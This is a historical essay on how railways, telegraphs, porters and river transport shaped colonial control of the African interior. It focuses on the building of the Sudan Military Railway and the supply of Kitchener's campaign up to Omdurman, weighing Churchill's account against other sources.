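# Railways and Telegraphs in the Colonial Control of the African Interior

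## Moving supplies and messages in the African interior before railways

Between the 1880s and the First World War, European powers conquered most of the African interior and then had to govern it. They built railways and telegraph lines inland to feed their armies, move small garrisons and pass orders between posts hundreds of miles apart. Most of the evidence on how much these works mattered comes from two British railways. The Sudan Military Railway ran from Wadi Halfa, on the Nile, across the Nubian Desert. It supplied the Anglo-Egyptian army that destroyed the Mahdist state, which was Islamic and ruled most of Sudan from 1885 to 1898. The Uganda Railway, built between 1896 and 1901, joined the port of Mombasa to Lake Victoria across what is now Kenya.

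A column with modern rifles and machine guns could defeat a much larger army in a morning, but it then ran out of food and had to march back, while the people it had defeated remained. Durable control meant being able to collect tax, enforce orders and put down revolts over many years without a new war of conquest. It required troops who could stay or return quickly. These troops needed a line of communications, the whole route by which an army or garrison gets supplies, reinforcements and orders from its base.

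Greiner (2022), in *Colonial Schemes and African Realities*, traces the German government's attempts to build roads between 1891 and 1907 in German East Africa, which covered today's mainland Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi. In 1898 Georg von Prittwitz und Gaffron, an officer of the Schutztruppe (the German colonial army, made up of African soldiers under German officers), marched inland from the coast along a roadway where the grass had been freshly cut on the orders of the deputy officer at Kilwa. Six days later he reached the end of the cut section. People told him that the deputy's influence did not extend past the village of Kungulio. Elsewhere villagers cleared the road while an official was present and stopped once he left, and in 1899 the Tabora district office had to equip a military expedition against a group that refused road work.

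Soldiers were not safe between stations either. On 17 August 1891, about 5,000 Hehe warriors ambushed a German expedition on a path near Iringa and killed 10 European officers, 290 soldiers and 200 porters. One of the few survivors concluded that the Germans could protect themselves only by turning the important paths into broad roads.

### Porters, animals and boats

European armies had railways at home, but colonial warfare forced the French and British to rely on stores and convoys, as *military supply and transport* (1911), an article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, observed. In most of East and Central Africa, porters carried the supplies. Rockel (1997), in *Caravan porters of the Nyika*, even calls porterage the only form of land transport in nineteenth-century East Africa. Porters were needed because the tsetse fly spreads trypanosomiasis, or sleeping sickness, which kills cattle,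 horses and mules. Rockel's claim is slightly overstated, since the Germans later kept some donkeys for local riding, but attempts to replace porters over long distances kept failing. The Church Missionary Society tried ox-carts inland from the Tanzanian coast in 1877 and lost almost all the animals. Early in the First World War, the authorities in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, sent 600 oxen with thirty wagons and 100 tons of stores from the railway to the north-eastern border, and none of the oxen survived the journey, according to Yorke (2016) in *War, Mobilisation and Colonial Crisis in Northern Rhodesia, 1914-1916*.

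Poor roads, as well as disease, hindered animal transport. According to Greiner, a settler who tried to start an ox-wagon service from Dar es Salaam in 1900 found that a light cart could manage on a good surface, but a heavy one got stuck at the first obstacle and porters had to take over its load. The typical road was a footpath about ten inches wide. Every year the rains washed out paths and brought colonial transport to a standstill, and grass grew over any path left unused for a few months.

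North of the fly belts, in Sudan and Ethiopia, armies could use camels and mules. These animals could carry more than a man could, but they also ate more, and where there was no grazing they had to carry their own fodder. British officers reckoned that a pack animal carrying nothing else could carry at most a month's food for itself, enough for about two weeks out and two weeks back. The British expedition to Abyssinia in 1868 needed 26,000 animals and 12,000 followers to support 10,000 fighting men. In a desert the column also had to carry water or march from well to well, so the enemy knew where it would go. In January 1885 Mahdist troops fought hard to keep a British column away from the wells at Abu Klea.

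Rivers were far better routes where steamers could use them. In the French campaign of 1892 in Dahomey, now Benin, General Dodds followed the river Wémé more than halfway from the coast to the capital and had little trouble with supplies until he left the river. But African rivers tend to break into rapids, such as the Nile cataracts, and their depth changes with the season. On the Nile in 1884 and 1885, British soldiers rowed their own supplies upstream. One column set out with what its staff believed was 100 days' food, then found that a third of the biscuit was bad, which cut the time it could operate by over a month.

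Northern Rhodesia also tried canoes. Yorke gives a peak of 12,000 paddlers in 2,000 canoes on the route through the Bangweulu swamps, and an early figure of 500 canoes for 3,000 to 4,000 porters' loads. If the canoes were alike, each had about six paddlers and carried six to eight loads, so a paddler moved little more at a time than a porter on foot. The canoes also stopped thirty miles short of the main depot at Kasama, and carriers had to take the loads the rest of the way.

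### How much a porter delivers

A porter who can find no food on the road eats from his own load. Suppose he carries a load L, eats c a day, and has to march d days to his destination and d days home. He delivers

L − 2dc

Yorke records that porters in Northern Rhodesia during the First World War carried a net load of 60 lb, ate 2½ lb of meal a day and walked 15 miles a day. A porter who fed himself from his load on the way out and back could deliver 35 lb after five days' march and 10 lb after ten. At twelve days, 180 miles from his base, he could deliver nothing. Cutting the ration to 2 lb would extend this limit only to fifteen days, or 225 miles. Many porters in Central Africa carried nearer 44 lb, and on the full ration they would reach the limit in under nine days.

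Supplies could go further than 180 miles if the army set up depots and divided the road among gangs of carriers. L. A. Wallace, who administered the territory for the British South Africa Company, worked this out for sections of five days' march, or 75 miles. On each section the carriers would eat 5/12 of the food they set out with and deliver 7/12. This was more efficient than sending one man the whole way, because each gang started with full loads, while a lone porter would spend his later days carrying a half-empty one. Kasama was 450 miles from the railway, or six sections, and delivering 7/12 on each would leave about 1/25 of the original food (Wallace's figure was 1/27). The border was another 150 miles beyond Kasama.

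These are the numbers of carriers that Wallace thought necessary to deliver a single ton of food a day, as Yorke reports them, with the ratio added:

| Distance | Food available on the road | Carriers bring their own food | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 miles | 750 | 1,800 | 2.4 |
| 300 miles | 1,500 | 7,150 | 4.8 |
| 450 miles | 2,250 | 23,300 | 10.4 |
| 600 miles | 3,000 | 71,000 | 23.7 |

The figures for a road with food are easy to check. A ton is 2,240 lb, or about 37 loads, and a trip of 150 miles and back takes twenty days, so 37 men must set out every day for twenty days before the first of them can go again, which requires about 750 men. Wallace's other figures are a few per cent higher than his own fractions give (the figure for the longest distance comes out nearer 66,000), but the difference is unimportant. He was writing a memorandum on how he and his civil servants overcame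 their transport difficulties, and had no reason to understate them. Still, the result follows from the load, the ration and the pace, none of which is surprising.

When porters can buy food, the 2d in the formula shrinks to the number of days on which they find none for sale. On a road with markets throughout, it is zero, so each porter delivers his whole load at any distance and the number of porters grows only in proportion to the miles. Nineteenth-century caravans depended on buying food along the way. People along the routes dug wells, held markets and charged a toll called hongo, usually in cloth. Greiner notes that when the residents of one branch route in south-central Tanzania could no longer feed the traffic after the 1840s, the caravans moved to another route through Ugogo. Most routes probably lay between Wallace's two cases. North-eastern Northern Rhodesia, with at most three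 people to the square mile and little surplus grain, was close to the worst.

Buying food locally made colonial garrisons depend on the harvests and goodwill of the people they were there to control. Villages sometimes fought caravans over tolls, and hungry porters raided village stores.

The East African campaign of the First World War pushed porterage to its limit. Hodges (1978) records in *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918* that Ugandan carriers on the road to Tabora in 1916 saw themselves as "the porters who carry the food of the porters who carry the food". In 1917 the British General Staff demanded 160,000 more porters. Officials called off the levy after raising just under 120,000, partly because they feared popular risings and partly because British East Africa and Uganda had no more fit men. Nearly a quarter of the porters in Belgian service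 in 1917 and 1918 died, compared with about 5 per cent of the African soldiers they supplied. The campaign shows the limits of porterage, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary garrison needed because the war was much larger than the conquests of the 1890s.

### Wires and mirrors

Without a telegraph, news of a revolt travelled only as fast as the person carrying it, as with the mail runners of German East Africa. If a post was 300 miles from the central reserve (the troops kept in one place to go wherever a revolt broke out), a runner covering 30 miles a day would take ten days to bring the news, and soldiers marching 15 miles a day would take another twenty to arrive. The distance and the runner's speed here are only illustrative. A telegraph would save the ten days it took to bring the news, and a railway would shorten the troops' twenty-day journey.

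A telegraph line is a wire on poles that carries coded electrical signals between stations. The sending operator presses a spring-loaded switch, called a key, to connect a battery to the wire. Current runs to the receiving station, passes through an electromagnet and goes into the ground through a buried metal plate. The earth completes the circuit, so one wire is enough. The electromagnet pulls an iron lever, which clicks or marks a strip of paper. Short and long presses of the key spell out letters in Morse code.

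Glass or porcelain insulators hold the wire away from the poles, because wet wood would let the current leak into the ground. Some current still leaks, and the wire's resistance weakens the signal further with every mile, so a long line needs relay stations. At a relay, the faint incoming current operates a sensitive switch that connects a fresh battery to the next stretch of wire. A clerk can do the same job by writing the message down and keying it again. Either way, an order travels hundreds of miles in minutes or hours. But a break anywhere on a single line stops traffic until someone repairs it.

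The heliograph, invented in 1869 by Henry Mance, a British telegraph engineer in the Persian Gulf service, sends Morse code by reflected sunlight and needs no wire. The operator aims a mirror on a tripod at a distant station, using a second mirror if the sun is behind him. A key tilts the mirror slightly, so that the flash appears and disappears at the other end. Because the sun's disc is about half a degree wide, the beam spreads by only about 50 feet per mile. At 30 miles it is about 1,500 feet across, and a person standing outside it sees nothing. An enemy has no line to cut, though he can still attack the stations. The two stations need a clear view of each other, usually from high ground. The method fails at night, in rain and under heavy cloud, and is nearly as useless in forest.

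### The claim under test

One argument is that supply and communication did more than battlefield weapons to make colonial control last. Winston Churchill made a similar point when he said that the Khalifa Abdallahi, the last ruler of the Mahdist state, was conquered on the railway. Among historians, the idea comes mainly from Daniel Headrick, who treated European technologies as "tools of empire" in a 1981 book.

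Greiner argues against that picture. Caravans in German East Africa left the new highways when the routes missed waterholes and markets, and villagers declined to maintain the roads. By the time the government turned to railways, only about 250 kilometres of highway existed even in part. On this account, the roads had no power of their own. This is strong evidence about roads but weaker evidence about railways, because trains can move troops whether or not caravans use the railway, although a railway still needs people to build it and keep it open.

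The clearest evidence against the claim would be a colony that stayed under control for many years without the lines. German East Africa is a possible example, since the Germans suppressed the Maji Maji War of 1905 to 1907 before either of their main railways had reached far inland, although a rising across much of the colony is hardly a sign of durable control. Northern Rhodesia is a different kind of example. In 1911 it had eighty-seven white district staff at thirty-five posts, and one of its officials later wrote that chiefs and headmen did most of the management. If local allies ruled the colony, neither the train nor the machine gun explains much. Yorke adds that this cheap arrangement nearly collapsed under the demands of the First World War.

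It would also count against the claim if a railway made no difference to the frequency of revolts or the collection of tax, or if the defeated side was as well supplied as the Europeans and lost to their firepower alone. The effects of supply and firepower are hard to separate because the Europeans usually had both better weapons and better supply. The most useful cases are those where they had only one of these advantages, or gained the two at different times. If people were already obeying and paying tax before the railhead (the furthest point that a railway under construction has reached) came near them, the railway cannot have established that control, though it may have made it cheaper to keep.

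## Building the Sudan Military Railway

In Sudan, the British had better weapons than their opponents more than ten years before they had a supply route that could keep an army in the country. Muhammad Ahmad, a religious leader who called himself the Mahdi, rose against Egyptian rule in 1881. He took Khartoum in January 1885, two days before the first steamers of a British relief expedition came within sight of it. He died that June, and his successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, ruled from Omdurman, across the river from Khartoum. The British withdrew down the Nile, leaving an unfinished railway. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the Egyptian government had built the first 33½ miles, from Wadi Halfa to Sarras, between 1873 and 1877. The British extended the line for the relief expedition. By 11 June 1885 the railhead was a few miles north of Ambigol Wells, according to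 *Sudan's First Railway* (2021), a study from the Sudan Archaeological Research Society, and the track eventually reached Akasha, 86 miles from Wadi Halfa. The Mahdists then wrecked the track south of Sarras. They burned the sleepers (the timbers under the rails) and tore up the rails, bending many of them, but left the embankments standing.

The best-known account of the railway is Churchill's *The River War* (1902). Churchill served in the campaign as a cavalry lieutenant and wrote as a partisan of it. But he reached Sudan only in August 1898, after the track was complete, so he learned about its construction from other people. Watson's *History of the Corps of Royal Engineers* (1954) tells the same story more drily. Watson finished the volume in 1914, and his corps later reprinted it. He was a colonel in the Royal Engineers, the British army's engineering corps, which supplied the officers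 who built the railway, so he had his own reasons to praise them. But his dates and distances sometimes differ from Churchill's in useful ways.

### The line along the Nile

In March 1896 the British government ordered an advance into Dongola, the province on the Nile south of Wadi Halfa. Herbert Kitchener led it as Sirdar, the British commander of the Egyptian army. He sent supplies by boat wherever he could, because boats carried more than any other transport and cost less. He needed a railway only to get past the rapids between Wadi Halfa and Kosheh. Above Kosheh, boats could use the river when it was high.

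Kitchener gave the work to a few lieutenants of the Royal Engineers, the best known of whom was Édouard Girouard, a Canadian. They had no trained workforce, so they enlisted a Railway Battalion of 800 men. It included Egyptians, Dinka, Shilluk and Jaalin, and Mahdist prisoners who still wore the tunics they had fought in. Another hundred civilians, mostly Sudanese ex-soldiers, learned to spike rails to sleepers, bolt rail ends together and straighten old rails. The engineers hired foremen from Lower Egypt at high pay, found most of them unsatisfactory, and gradually replaced them with men from the battalion. They controlled the trains by telephone, which required clerks who could read and write. Some of the first recruits could write only their own names, with difficulty, so the engineers opened two schools under palm trees at Wadi Halfa, with twenty pupils.

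The line advanced by about half a mile a day at first. It reached Akasha on 26 June and Kosheh on 4 August. Watson and Churchill agree on the Kosheh date but differ slightly on how far Kosheh is from Wadi Halfa. Watson gives 116 miles, while Churchill gives 108 in one sentence and then describes three sections that add up to 118.

Three weeks later, on 25 August 1896, a storm broke and washed away part of the line. Churchill puts the damage at "more than twelve miles" in one chapter and "nearly fourteen" in the next, while Watson gives twelve. Watson says that the rain lasted three days. The engineers had assumed that it hardly ever rained there. In *Towards Khartoum*, his book on the 1896 campaign, the newspaper correspondent Atteridge explains why the damage was so severe. In a wet country an engineer lays the track along the side of a valley, above the flood, and builds culverts to let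 water pass under the embankments. South of Sarras the track ran for miles along the valley floor, and the embankments had no culverts. The flood swept away some of the banks and left rails and sleepers hanging in the air.

The storm also broke the telegraph wires, but the telephone still worked, and Kitchener used it to gather 5,000 men at the damaged sections. They had trains running again in seven days. The repair averaged nearly two miles a day, over three times the usual pace of construction that spring, but it used more than five times as many men and the route was already chosen. Such a quick repair was possible because an army was camped along the line, whereas a peacetime garrison would not have had 5,000 men to spare.

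Kitchener took the town of Dongola in September and moved most of his army up the river to around Merawi. Then the Nile fell, and boats could no longer cover the stretch below Kerma. The engineers had to extend the railway from Kosheh to Kerma, a distance of 95 miles according to Churchill and 100 according to Watson. They began laying track on 9 October and finished in early May 1897, averaging just under half a mile a day. The work was slow partly because the same trains had to carry food for the army and rails for the builders. The engineers stopped construction three times so that the army could restock. Their eight locomotives were worn out, and often only three ran. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, calls the line poorly constructed and dates its abandonment to 1905. But 56 miles of the extension crossed desert, and building them taught the engineers how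 to do the larger job that came next.

### Choosing a route to Abu Hamed

Kitchener needed a large force to defeat the Khalifa's army at Omdurman, and camels could not carry enough food for one so far south. He therefore needed a railway to a point on the Nile from which boats could reach Omdurman. The Nile between Merawi and Abu Hamed is a series of cataracts, and both banks were too broken to extend the existing line along the river at a reasonable cost. He was also short of time and money, since French expeditions were heading for the upper Nile and Egypt was poor.

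Watson describes an older plan for a line, designed under the Khedive Ismail, who ruled Egypt in the 1860s and 1870s. The line would have crossed the Nile at Koheh, followed the west bank through Dongola, and then cut across the desert to Metemma, about a hundred miles north of Omdurman. It needed a long and expensive bridge, and the Mahdists held the far end. A shorter variant would have started at Korti, on the Nile below Merawi, and followed the track that a British column had taken to Metemma in 1885. A third option was a line from Suakin, on the Red Sea, over the coastal hills to Berber.

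The Khalifa was likely to defend both Metemma and Berber, so Kitchener would need a large army to take either town and a railway to feed that army. But he could not safely build a railway towards a town that the enemy held, because the deserts on the way had scattered wells. Small raiding parties could have watered their animals there, cut the track and starved the army at the end of it.

A small force could capture Abu Hamed, at the northern tip of the great bend in the Nile. The Khalifa regarded it as an outpost, and the British believed its garrison had no more than 600 men. Kitchener's troops near Merawi could reach it along the river bank with only camels to carry their supplies. The engineers could therefore start building from Wadi Halfa towards Abu Hamed before the troops had captured it, stop partway while they did so, and then continue.

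The lack of water protected the engineers from raiders. There were few wells between Wadi Halfa and Abu Hamed, so raiders would have found it hard to reach the track or stay near it. The engineers could bring water from the Nile by train.

Churchill writes that eminent railway engineers in England unanimously declared the desert line impossible, that distinguished soldiers called it absurd, and that Kitchener considered their advice and ordered the line anyway. Churchill names none of these experts, and the story flatters Kitchener. Watson reports only that the Royal Engineers surveyed the desert at the end of 1896 and found no great difficulties. The survey seems a better guide to what Kitchener knew when he decided. Kitchener still had to choose where to start the line. Korosko, further down the Nile, would have saved boats from Aswan two days' journey upstream, but Kitchener chose Wadi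 Halfa, which already had workshops and a railway terminus.

The plan still depended on earlier conquests. The troops who were to take Abu Hamed ate food brought by the river railway and then by boat, so Kitchener was using one railway to make the next one safe. He also benefited from the Khalifa's choices. In June 1897 the Khalifa sent his general Mahmud north with more than 10,000 men. They stopped at Metemma, where the Jaalin had revolted, and stormed the town on 1 July. The Khalifa sent only a small reinforcement to Abu Hamed. If he had sent Mahmud's army there, Kitchener would have faced the same problem that had ruled out Berber and Metemma.

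### Girouard's estimate and the workforce

Kitchener asked Girouard to work out everything the line would need. The quantities depended on one another. Each train of rails had to carry water for its engine, which took up wagons that could otherwise have carried rails. The track-layers and the soldiers guarding them needed food and drink, which meant more trains, and these trains used still more water. Girouard had to know how much water each engine used before he could settle the number of trains a day, and he needed that number to know how many engines to buy. He also listed the lathes, lamps, signals, oil, coal and spare parts, and the result was a volume several inches thick.

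He then went to England and ordered fifteen new engines and two hundred trucks. The gauge, or distance between the rails, was 3 ft 6 in. Grace's Guide explains that Kitchener used this width because he was reusing rails and rolling stock from the old line, and that it became the standard for later main lines in Sudan.

Churchill claims that Girouard's estimate was so accurate that the working parties never had to wait for even a piece of brass wire, which is probably an exaggeration. He also reports that the railway eventually needed nearly forty engines. They came in ten patterns, each with its own spare parts, and the old ones kept breaking down. Part of the increase came after the line passed Abu Hamed and had to supply a much larger army, which Girouard may not have been planning for. Still, neither account records a long stoppage in 1897 for lack of materials, which was a considerable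 achievement on a line where every bolt came from Wadi Halfa or beyond.

Girouard's officers enlisted another 1,500 men in the Railway Battalion and trained them while the line to Kerma was still under construction. European foremen ran the new workshops at Wadi Halfa, where the staff spoke seven languages and worked day and night. Churchill presents the labourers as willing, but he had little way of knowing what they thought, and he does not discuss what they earned or whether the prisoners among them could refuse. He counts two deaths among the eight engineer officers who laid the Dongola and desert lines, but gives no figure for the labourers. Watson attributes the officers' deaths to cholera and enteric fever.

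### A day at the railhead

The railhead was a moving town of tents for about 2,500 people. It had a station, stores, a canteen, a post office and a telegraph office. At three in the morning an engine took out the men who built the embankment for the track. At dawn the material train arrived from Wadi Halfa with 2,500 yards of rails, sleepers and fittings, and the track-laying gangs rode it to the end of the line.

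At the end of the track, the men unloaded enough material for a hundred yards. They laid the sleepers, placed the rails on top and spiked them to every second sleeper, which was just enough to hold the train. The 80-ton engine then crept forward over the new track, and the men unloaded the next hundred yards. They did this 25 times for each trainload. Other gangs followed, spiking the remaining sleepers and packing ballast around them to keep the track steady. By evening the engine could take everyone back to camp over a finished line. Each gang had a fixed task for the day and went home when it was done.

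A second train came at noon with food and water for the 2,000 workmen and the half-battalion that guarded them, as well as mail, newspapers and whisky. Both trains went back empty. If one failed to arrive, the camp had only three days' water in reserve.

Every load of rails included telegraph poles, insulators and wire, so the telegraph advanced with the track. Lieutenant Manifold, the engineer in charge of the telegraph, also ran a wire from Merawi to Abu Hamed, completing a loop with one side along the desert railway and the other along the Nile. If the wire broke on one side, the operators could in principle send messages round the other way. More immediately, Kitchener could direct the builders and the river garrisons from the same place.

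### Water

For the first seven months all the water came from the Nile at Wadi Halfa. Camels could not have carried enough for steam engines, so the engineers bought a hundred 1,500-gallon tanks, mounted them on trucks and joined them with hoses. A full tank held nearly seven tons of water. Each engine had to haul enough for the journey out and back, with a reserve in case of accident, and the amount grew with every mile of new track.

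Girouard also had to allow for a climb in his calculations. Churchill says that the desert looked flat but rose steadily to 1,600 feet above Wadi Halfa. *The Soudan Railway*, a report by a correspondent of *The Times* that New Zealand's *Manawatu Herald* reprinted in November 1897, puts the summit about 108 miles out, at an altitude of 2,100 feet, and says this was 500 feet above the Nile at Wadi Halfa. The town was actually only about 400 feet above sea level. The correspondent or the printer probably confused the town's altitude with the height of the climb, since 2,100 less 500 is exactly Churchill's figure. A rise of 1,600 feet over 108 miles is gentle, at about 1 in 360, but a heavy train uses noticeably more steam on it than on level track.

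According to Churchill, the trains would in the end have spent a third of their carrying capacity on water for their own engines. This is the porter's problem again, and the formula has the same form. If a train can haul a load C and its engine uses w of water per mile, then at a distance of D miles it delivers

C − 2Dw

A train would still deliver two-thirds of its load to Abu Hamed, roughly 230 miles away. At that rate of loss, it could travel about 690 miles before it had nothing left to deliver, while a porter on full rations reached that point at 180 miles. The comparison is rough, because an engine uses more water uphill and less when it pulls empty wagons home.

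Two wells then eased the burden. In early July 1897 the engineers began digging at No. 4 Station, 77 miles from Wadi Halfa, and after five weeks they found plenty of water. Churchill gives the depth as 90 feet. The Bay of Plenty Times' *The Soudan Railway*, another New Zealand press report of November 1897, gives 60 feet and treats finding water in the desert as odd. In October a well at No. 6 Station, 55 miles further on, yielded even more.

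Without wells along the line, an engine would have needed water for a round trip of almost 470 miles when the railhead was close to Abu Hamed. An engine that refilled at No. 6 Station needed enough for about 200 miles. If engines used the same amount of water on every mile, this reduced water's share of the load from a third to about a seventh.

Watson gives the impression that the engineers had expected the wells from the start. He writes that the survey showed they could get water by digging at certain points, and that otherwise they would have had to bring it in tanks. But Churchill and the Manawatu Herald both report that they did bring it in tanks, for months. According to Churchill, the surveyors found no water but marked two likely places for wells. Kitchener ordered the digging on his own initiative, and local Arabs laughed at the idea. Eight deeper borings made later found no water.

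Two successes in ten attempts suggest luck, though the surveyors deserve some credit if the two wells were at the places they had marked, as they probably were. Churchill estimates that the wells brought completion forward by nearly a month, so the railway did not depend on them. Girouard had planned to finish it without them.

### How fast the track advanced

The builders started digging on 1 January 1897, but most of them were still working on the line to Kerma, and by early May they had laid only about forty miles of track. Full-scale track-laying began on 8 May. On 20 July, with the railhead about a hundred miles from Abu Hamed, the engineers stopped for fear of camel-mounted raiders.

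Major-General Archibald Hunter left the Merawi area on 29 July with about 3,600 men. They marched mostly at night, covering 146 miles by Churchill's account and 131 by Watson's. On 7 August they stormed Abu Hamed and killed or captured most of the garrison. Work on the railway resumed at once. Churchill dates its arrival at Abu Hamed to 1 November, and Watson to 31 October.

The day's difference in arrival is trivial, but the two authors differ more seriously about how far the track had got by the halt, and this changes the average pace:

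| | Churchill | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Track complete at the halt | 130 miles, 20 July | 115 miles, end of July |
| Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed | 232 miles | 234 miles |
| Average pace from 8 May to the halt | 1.2 miles a day | 0.9 miles a day |
| Average pace from 7 August to Abu Hamed | 1.2 miles a day | 1.4 miles a day |

Both columns start from forty miles on 8 May because Watson gives no figure for that date. The 232-mile figure comes from the distance Churchill gives to a station sixteen miles past Abu Hamed.

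Churchill's own figures show that the pace hardly changed after the halt, though he writes that it "became remarkable". Watson's figures show an increase of roughly half and fit the other evidence better. The Manawatu Herald gives a mile and a half a day while the line was still under construction, and one trainload was enough for 2,500 yards (1.4 miles). Churchill may have counted prepared embankment and Watson only finished track, though neither explains what he counted.

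On their best day the builders surveyed, embanked and laid 5,300 yards, or three miles. This was about two and a half times the daily average on Churchill's figures, and a little over twice the average on Watson's. It took more than two ordinary trainloads of material, so they must have had a stock of rails at the railhead or extra trains that day. The men could evidently lay track faster than trains could usually deliver it. The correspondent in the Manawatu Herald similarly wrote that progress depended entirely on the transport and workshops behind the railhead. He expected two miles a day before long, but neither set of figures suggests that the builders kept up that pace.

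### From Abu Hamed to the Atbara

The engineers had seventeen miles of track left when they reached Abu Hamed and used nearly all of it to extend the line south to Dakhesh. Boats should have been able to take over from there, since earlier surveys had declared the Nile above Abu Hamed navigable all year, and Kitchener's plan relied on this. But cataracts appeared as the river fell that winter, and Kitchener had to find more money to extend the railway, first to Bashtinab, then to Abadia, and finally to where the Atbara joins the Nile.

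This part of the line was slower to build. It advanced less than half a mile a day on average and reached Bashtinab, about sixty miles from Abu Hamed, on 10 March 1898. Trains that should have carried rails were bringing up a British brigade and its food, and the advance of Mahmud's army towards Berber also delayed the work. The next fifty miles, across desert to Abadia, took 56 days and were complete on 5 May. Rain fell regularly further south, and this time the engineers allowed for it by building ten bridges and sixty culverts, which required more than 1,000 tons of extra material. The railway reached the Atbara on 3 July 1898, eighteen months after work had begun at Wadi Halfa.

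## Supplying the Sudan campaign and holding the country afterwards

The railway reached the Atbara only two months before the battle that ended the main campaign. Until then the army depended on a supply route that combined trains, boats and camels, and the worst period was the last four months of 1897. According to the Egypt Study Circle's *The Reconquest of the Sudan*, Kitchener's troops entered Berber at the end of August, less than a month after they took Abu Hamed. The railhead was still in the Nubian Desert, and nobody had expected to feed a garrison so far ahead of it.

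At first, strings of camels carried food along the river from Merawi to Abu Hamed. Churchill says that they always lost at least 30 per cent of their loads on the way. In 1896, boats on the cataracts between Wadi Halfa and Kosheh had lost half of their cargo on average to theft and water damage.

### A box of biscuits

By December 1897 the railhead was at Dakhesh, sixteen miles south of Abu Hamed. Churchill lists the ten stages by which a box of biscuits then travelled from Cairo to Berber:

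| Stage | Transport | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo to Nag Hammadi | Train | 340 |
| Nag Hammadi to Aswan | Boat | 205 |
| Aswan to Shellal | Train | 6 |
| Shellal to Wadi Halfa | Boat | 226 |
| Wadi Halfa to Dakhesh | Military railway | 248 |
| Dakhesh to Shereik | Boat | 45 |
| Shereik to Bashtinab | Camel | 13 |
| Bashtinab to Omsheyo | Boat | 25 |
| Omsheyo to Geneinetti | Camel | 11 |
| Geneinetti to Berber | Boat | 22 |

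The whole journey was 1,141 miles. The first five stages covered nine-tenths of the distance and required four changes of transport. The last five covered only 116 miles but required five more changes, counting the one at Dakhesh. Every ton of supplies for 10,000 men took this route, which could deliver no more in a day than its weakest stage could carry. If the wind failed on the 25 miles beyond Bashtinab, food piled up on the bank there while the troops at Berber drew on their reserves.

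Camels carried the box only 24 miles, about 2 per cent of the way, but the army still had to keep camels, drivers and fodder at two places on the river. As the track advanced, trains replaced the last five stages one by one. Once the track reached the Atbara in July 1898, a box loaded at Wadi Halfa could stay in the same truck all the way to the main camp.

Trains then brought three months' stores to the Atbara in less than a week. Churchill gives no tonnage, but his other figures make this plausible. He says the army on the upper river ate 20 tons of flour a day for more than a year. Three months' flour would be 1,800 tons, or 300 tons a day over six days. According to SARS, a trainload of railway material on the older line weighed 260 to 300 tons in 1896. The flour alone therefore needed about one full train a day, and meat, fodder and ammunition needed others. A line with nearly forty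 engines could manage this if most were working.

The same flour would have filled 67,200 porters' loads of 60 lb each. Porters could not have delivered it across the desert, because Abu Hamed was well beyond the distance a man could cover while eating from his own load, even without counting the water he would need.

The railway also carried soldiers, sometimes by a long detour. After the capture of Berber, Kitchener needed the four battalions he had left at Merawi. They floated down the Nile to Kerma, then travelled about 450 miles by train through Wadi Halfa and across the desert to Dakhesh. Hunter's route along the river bank was much shorter, but the railway spared them a desert march and the use of camels that the supply officers wanted elsewhere.

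The army had to find food before the trains could carry it. Egypt had a poor harvest in 1895, and in early 1896 the stores on the frontier were almost empty. The army had to buy 4,000 tons of sorghum and 1,000 tons of barley from India and Russia before it could begin the campaign. It already had a good source of biscuit, because in 1892 the Egyptian War Department had turned an old gun factory near Cairo into a food works that could make 60,000 rations a day.

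Even with the railway complete, the last part of the route to Omdurman was still the river. Egypt Study Circle notes that the army waited at the Atbara until mid-August for reinforcements and for the Nile to rise. Churchill therefore exaggerates when he claims that the completed railway allowed Britain to send great armies into Sudan in any season.

### Gunboats in pieces

The army wanted armed steamers on the upper Nile to carry supplies and shell the banks, but cataracts obstructed the river. In August 1896 the army hauled seven steamers up the Second Cataract by hand. At its narrowest point, the channel was 35 feet wide and the river dropped ten feet in seventy yards. The crews took the guns and ammunition out of the first boat and put out its fires, and about 2,000 men then hauled it through with cables. Each boat took an hour and a half to travel roughly a hundred yards.

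An eighth boat, the *Zafir*, went round the cataract by train. According to SARS, the first four sections of its hull reached Kosheh on 16 August 1896, and workers assembled and launched it there. Kitchener was on board on 11 September when a cylinder burst after the paddle wheel had turned about twice. The army fought at Hafir a week later without its strongest boat, and the other gunboats could not silence the Mahdist batteries by themselves.

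The desert railway allowed the engineers to use this method again further south. For the last advance Kitchener ordered three new gunboats from England, the *Sultan*, *Melik* and *Sheikh*. Trains carried them across the desert in sections, and the railway officers had to make special arrangements for these wide loads to pass other trains at the sidings. Kitchener spent much of the summer of 1898 at Abadia overseeing their assembly. (British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* calls one of the boats *Sudan*, but this must be a slip, since the *Sultan* appears by name in later operations.)

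Each of the three had a 12-pounder gun, a howitzer, two Nordenfelt guns and four water-cooled Maxim machine guns. The railway had carried them past the cataracts between Merawi and Abu Hamed, where another steamer, the *El Teb*, had been a wreck for part of 1897. But the *Zafir* sprang a leak near Metemma on 28 August 1898 and sank, five days before the battle of Omdurman.

### What brought the army to Omdurman and what won the battle

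Churchill's remark that the Khalifa was conquered on the railway follows from an argument about weapons. In a war between equal armies, he writes, bravery or chance can upset the best preparations. But he thinks victory over an enemy without modern weapons in flat country is almost certain, so the only serious problem is getting the army there. He even says of July 1898 that "though the battle was not yet fought, the victory was won". Because Churchill takes the superiority of the British guns for granted, his argument cannot show that supply mattered more than firepower. Without that firepower, there would have been no reason to expect victory.

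On 2 September 1898 the Anglo-Egyptian army stood in a long curve with its back to the Nile. Churchill puts its strength at 25,800 men, 8,200 of them British and the rest from the Egyptian army. It had 44 guns and 20 Maxims ashore, and the gunboats carried 36 guns and 24 Maxims. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman* gives only 7,500 British and 12,500 Egyptians. Churchill's figures are probably better, since he lists the units, although he may have included men who were not in the line. The Khalifa had about 52,000 men. His 12,000 main riflemen had poor ammunition, and most of the others carried swords or spears.

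The Khalifa sent about 15,000 men straight at the camp. The artillery opened fire when they were about 3,000 yards away, and about twenty shells struck one dense group in its first minute in view. Infantry and Maxims then fired until the rifles were too hot to hold and the soldiers had to swap them with the reserve companies. Churchill, watching from behind the troops, saw a ragged line of attackers still advancing at 800 yards. The first shells from the Mahdist guns had fallen fifty yards short of the fence. Later attacks from two directions also failed, partly because the two forces did not strike together.

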